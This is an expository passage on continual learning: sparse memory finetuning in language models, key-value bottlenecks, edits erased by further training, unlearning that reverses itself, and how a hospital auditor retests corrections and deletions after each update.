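Language models can also store new facts in a limited part of their weights. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, built a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced one of its layers with a memory of a million key-value slots. Each token selects at most 128 of them. Training every slot that the new text selected still caused forgetting, since some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore rank the slots by how much more the new text uses them than ordinary text does:

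$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\;\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the new batch selects slot *i*, $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary text (1,000 in the main tests), and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches that select the slot. Training then changes only the values of the highest-ranked slots.

Suppose a batch makes 10,000 selections. One slot is selected 200 times but also appears in 950 of the ordinary batches, so it scores 0.001. Another is selected only 50 times but appears in just four ordinary batches, so it scores 0.026 and is far more likely to be updated.

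Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and measured its F1 score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions. The score fell by 89% after full finetuning, which updates every weight, and by 71% after LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing layers. It fell by 11% after sparse memory finetuning, which updated 500 slots at a time, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. Each method used the optimizer that suited it best, but the sparse method also forgot less when all three used the same one.

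A single fact is spread across many of these slots, and different wordings of the same fact typically had between 100 and 500 selected slots in common. An auditor could undo a batch by logging the old values and restoring them, but only if no later batch had changed the same slots.

Two follow-up studies added memory layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with half a billion weights. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared the TF-IDF ranking above with one based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Which ranking preserved more old knowledge depended on the new task. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) trained the model on 60,000 medical exam questions and tested what it had learned and forgotten.

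| Method | Medical exam (new task) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Memory added, KL ranking | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Memory added, TF-IDF ranking | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
| Memory in place of original layers, KL ranking | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full finetuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

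The best low-forgetting version learned about half as much as the two standard methods, and the version with TF-IDF ranking learned almost nothing. Lin and colleagues found no such reduction in learning, perhaps because their model had its memory from the start of pretraining. The table doesn't show how much LoRA would have forgotten if its training had stopped at the same 2.5-point gain, so part of the sparse method's advantage may come from learning less. The study, which Gupta and colleagues describe as work in progress, tested one small model with 1,000 questions per measure.

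### The key-value bottleneck

The discrete key-value bottleneck limits interference because each training image changes only the values in the slots it selects. In *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck*, Träuble, Goyal and colleagues (2022) trained it on two CIFAR-10 classes at a time, passing over each pair 2,000 times and never returning to earlier classes. With CLIP as the encoder, its final accuracy over all ten classes was 91.3%, about the same as when it trained on all of them together. Linear classifiers on the same features forgot much of what they had learned about the earlier classes.

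Final accuracy depended heavily on the encoder and was only 62.5% with a ResNet-50 trained without labels. Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that the bottleneck trades a little accuracy for stability. *Efficient Continual Learning for Small Language Models with a Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (2024) reports results on text comparable to those of dedicated methods, provided the keys are well placed.

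### Where interference returns

Similar inputs can share a slot. When Träuble and colleagues reduced the number of key-value pairs to 256 or fewer, training in stages began to give different results from training on all the classes together, probably because more classes shared each slot. Suppose training on several melanoma photographs has moved a slot's value toward "malignant", and each new photograph that selects the slot moves the value 10% of the way toward its label. After 20 benign photographs, only 12% of the old value remains. A visual memory would still contain the melanomas' rows and could still use them to classify new photographs.

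New rows can outvote old ones even when every label is correct and the old rows are unchanged. Suppose 15 of a lesion's 25 nearest neighbors are malignant and 10 are benign. A screening program then doubles the number of benign photographs in that region of the memory and adds no melanomas. The malignant share falls from 60% to 43%, and the answer changes to "benign". This may be appropriate if the classifier will now be used mostly on screening patients. If the hospital has merely photographed more healthy moles, the classifier will miss melanomas that it used to recognize.

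The certified radius applies to honest additions as well as poisoned ones. A diagnosis decided by a plurality vote of 15 to 10 has a radius of 2, so three new photographs could reverse it. The auditor should recheck diagnoses with such narrow margins after each upload.

Interference can also return if the hospital has to train the encoder further to handle a new camera or a new disease. The encoder's weights are as vulnerable as those of any other network, so training only on the new photographs could weaken the features that separate the old diagnoses. Recomputing every row afterward can't restore a distinction that the encoder no longer makes.

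### Whether an earlier correction survives

In an ordinary network, later training can erase a correction even if the new data is unrelated to it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts in language models, then trained the models further on other questions. The table gives the share of 1,000 edits that worked. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are methods that write new facts into a network's weights.

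| Model and editing method | Before further training | After LoRA | After full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Full finetuning hardly affected the edits in GPT-J but destroyed most of those in Llama 2, so an auditor can't assume that results from one model apply to another. Freezing the edited layer doesn't reliably protect edits either. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that it helped preserve them, but Cheng and colleagues found that training only the unedited layers erased more edits than training all layers.

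Deletions can also fail in the opposite way, when later training restores the removed knowledge. Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025), in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, divided 200 image classes into 20 tasks and had a network learn some tasks and unlearn others in a random order. Accuracy on one unlearned task rose again as the network learned later tasks, even though none of the stored examples came from the unlearned task. This happened with every standard unlearning method they tested except SCRUB, which had already ruined the network. They attribute the recovery to similarities between the tasks. Using a separate network for each task would make deletion permanent, but the model would grow with every task, and learning one task couldn't help with another.

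Later deletions can also undo earlier ones. *CATA* (2026) found that accuracy on unlearned classes partly recovered after the network processed more unlearning requests. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026) suggests that this happens because each new request moves the boundaries between classes, which can put the features of forgotten images back on the side where the network recognizes them. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) reports the same kind of failure for single training images in image generators.

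In a visual memory, later training can't bring back a deleted row, but ordinary operations can. A clinic may upload the photograph again, or a technician may restore an old backup. A nightly import from the patient database may also overwrite a corrected label with the original one, so the auditor should correct the database too. Shah and colleagues removed classes from a key-value bottleneck by masking slots. A removed class could return if later training included its images, because those images now select other slots and would train them.

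### Testing corrections over time

The auditor can keep the cases she used to check her edits, such as photographs of new melanomas with a blue square added, as a fixed test set. The test set can't include photographs of patients who have withdrawn their data.

After every update, she runs the cases again and calculates what Cheng and colleagues call the edit flip ratio:

$$\text{EFR}=\frac{\text{corrections that worked before the update and fail after it}}{\text{corrections that worked before the update}}$$

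Suppose 110 of 120 corrections worked at first, and 22 of those 110 fail after an update. The update broke 20% of the working corrections. If six of the ten corrections that had failed at first now happen to work, the overall success rate falls only from 92% to 78%, which understates how many corrections the update broke.

She needs a control, because updates also change answers that nobody has edited. She can take 110 similar photographs that the classifier got right before the update and count how many it now gets wrong. If it gets only four wrong, the corrections are much more fragile than the classifier's other correct answers.

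The best control for a deletion is a network that never saw the deleted photographs but receives the same later training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) explains that such a network should ideally not recover the forgotten content from harmless new data, whereas a network that has unlearned the content often does. If only the edited network improves on the test cases, the deletion hid information that remained in its weights.

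*ICU-Bench* (2026) followed the first deletion through a sequence of 100 unlearning tasks and found that accuracy on the forgotten material could fall and then rebound at intermediate or later stages. A hospital that tests only at the end of the year could therefore miss months in which the backdoor worked again.

With a visual memory, she first checks that the deleted rows are still absent and the corrected labels haven't changed. She then searches the new uploads for near-copies of the deleted photographs and reruns the test cases that have a new entry among their nearest neighbors. With an ordinary network, she has to rerun every test case. If corrections have failed in that network, she can restore the weights from before the update and repeat the training with the corrected photographs mixed into the new data.
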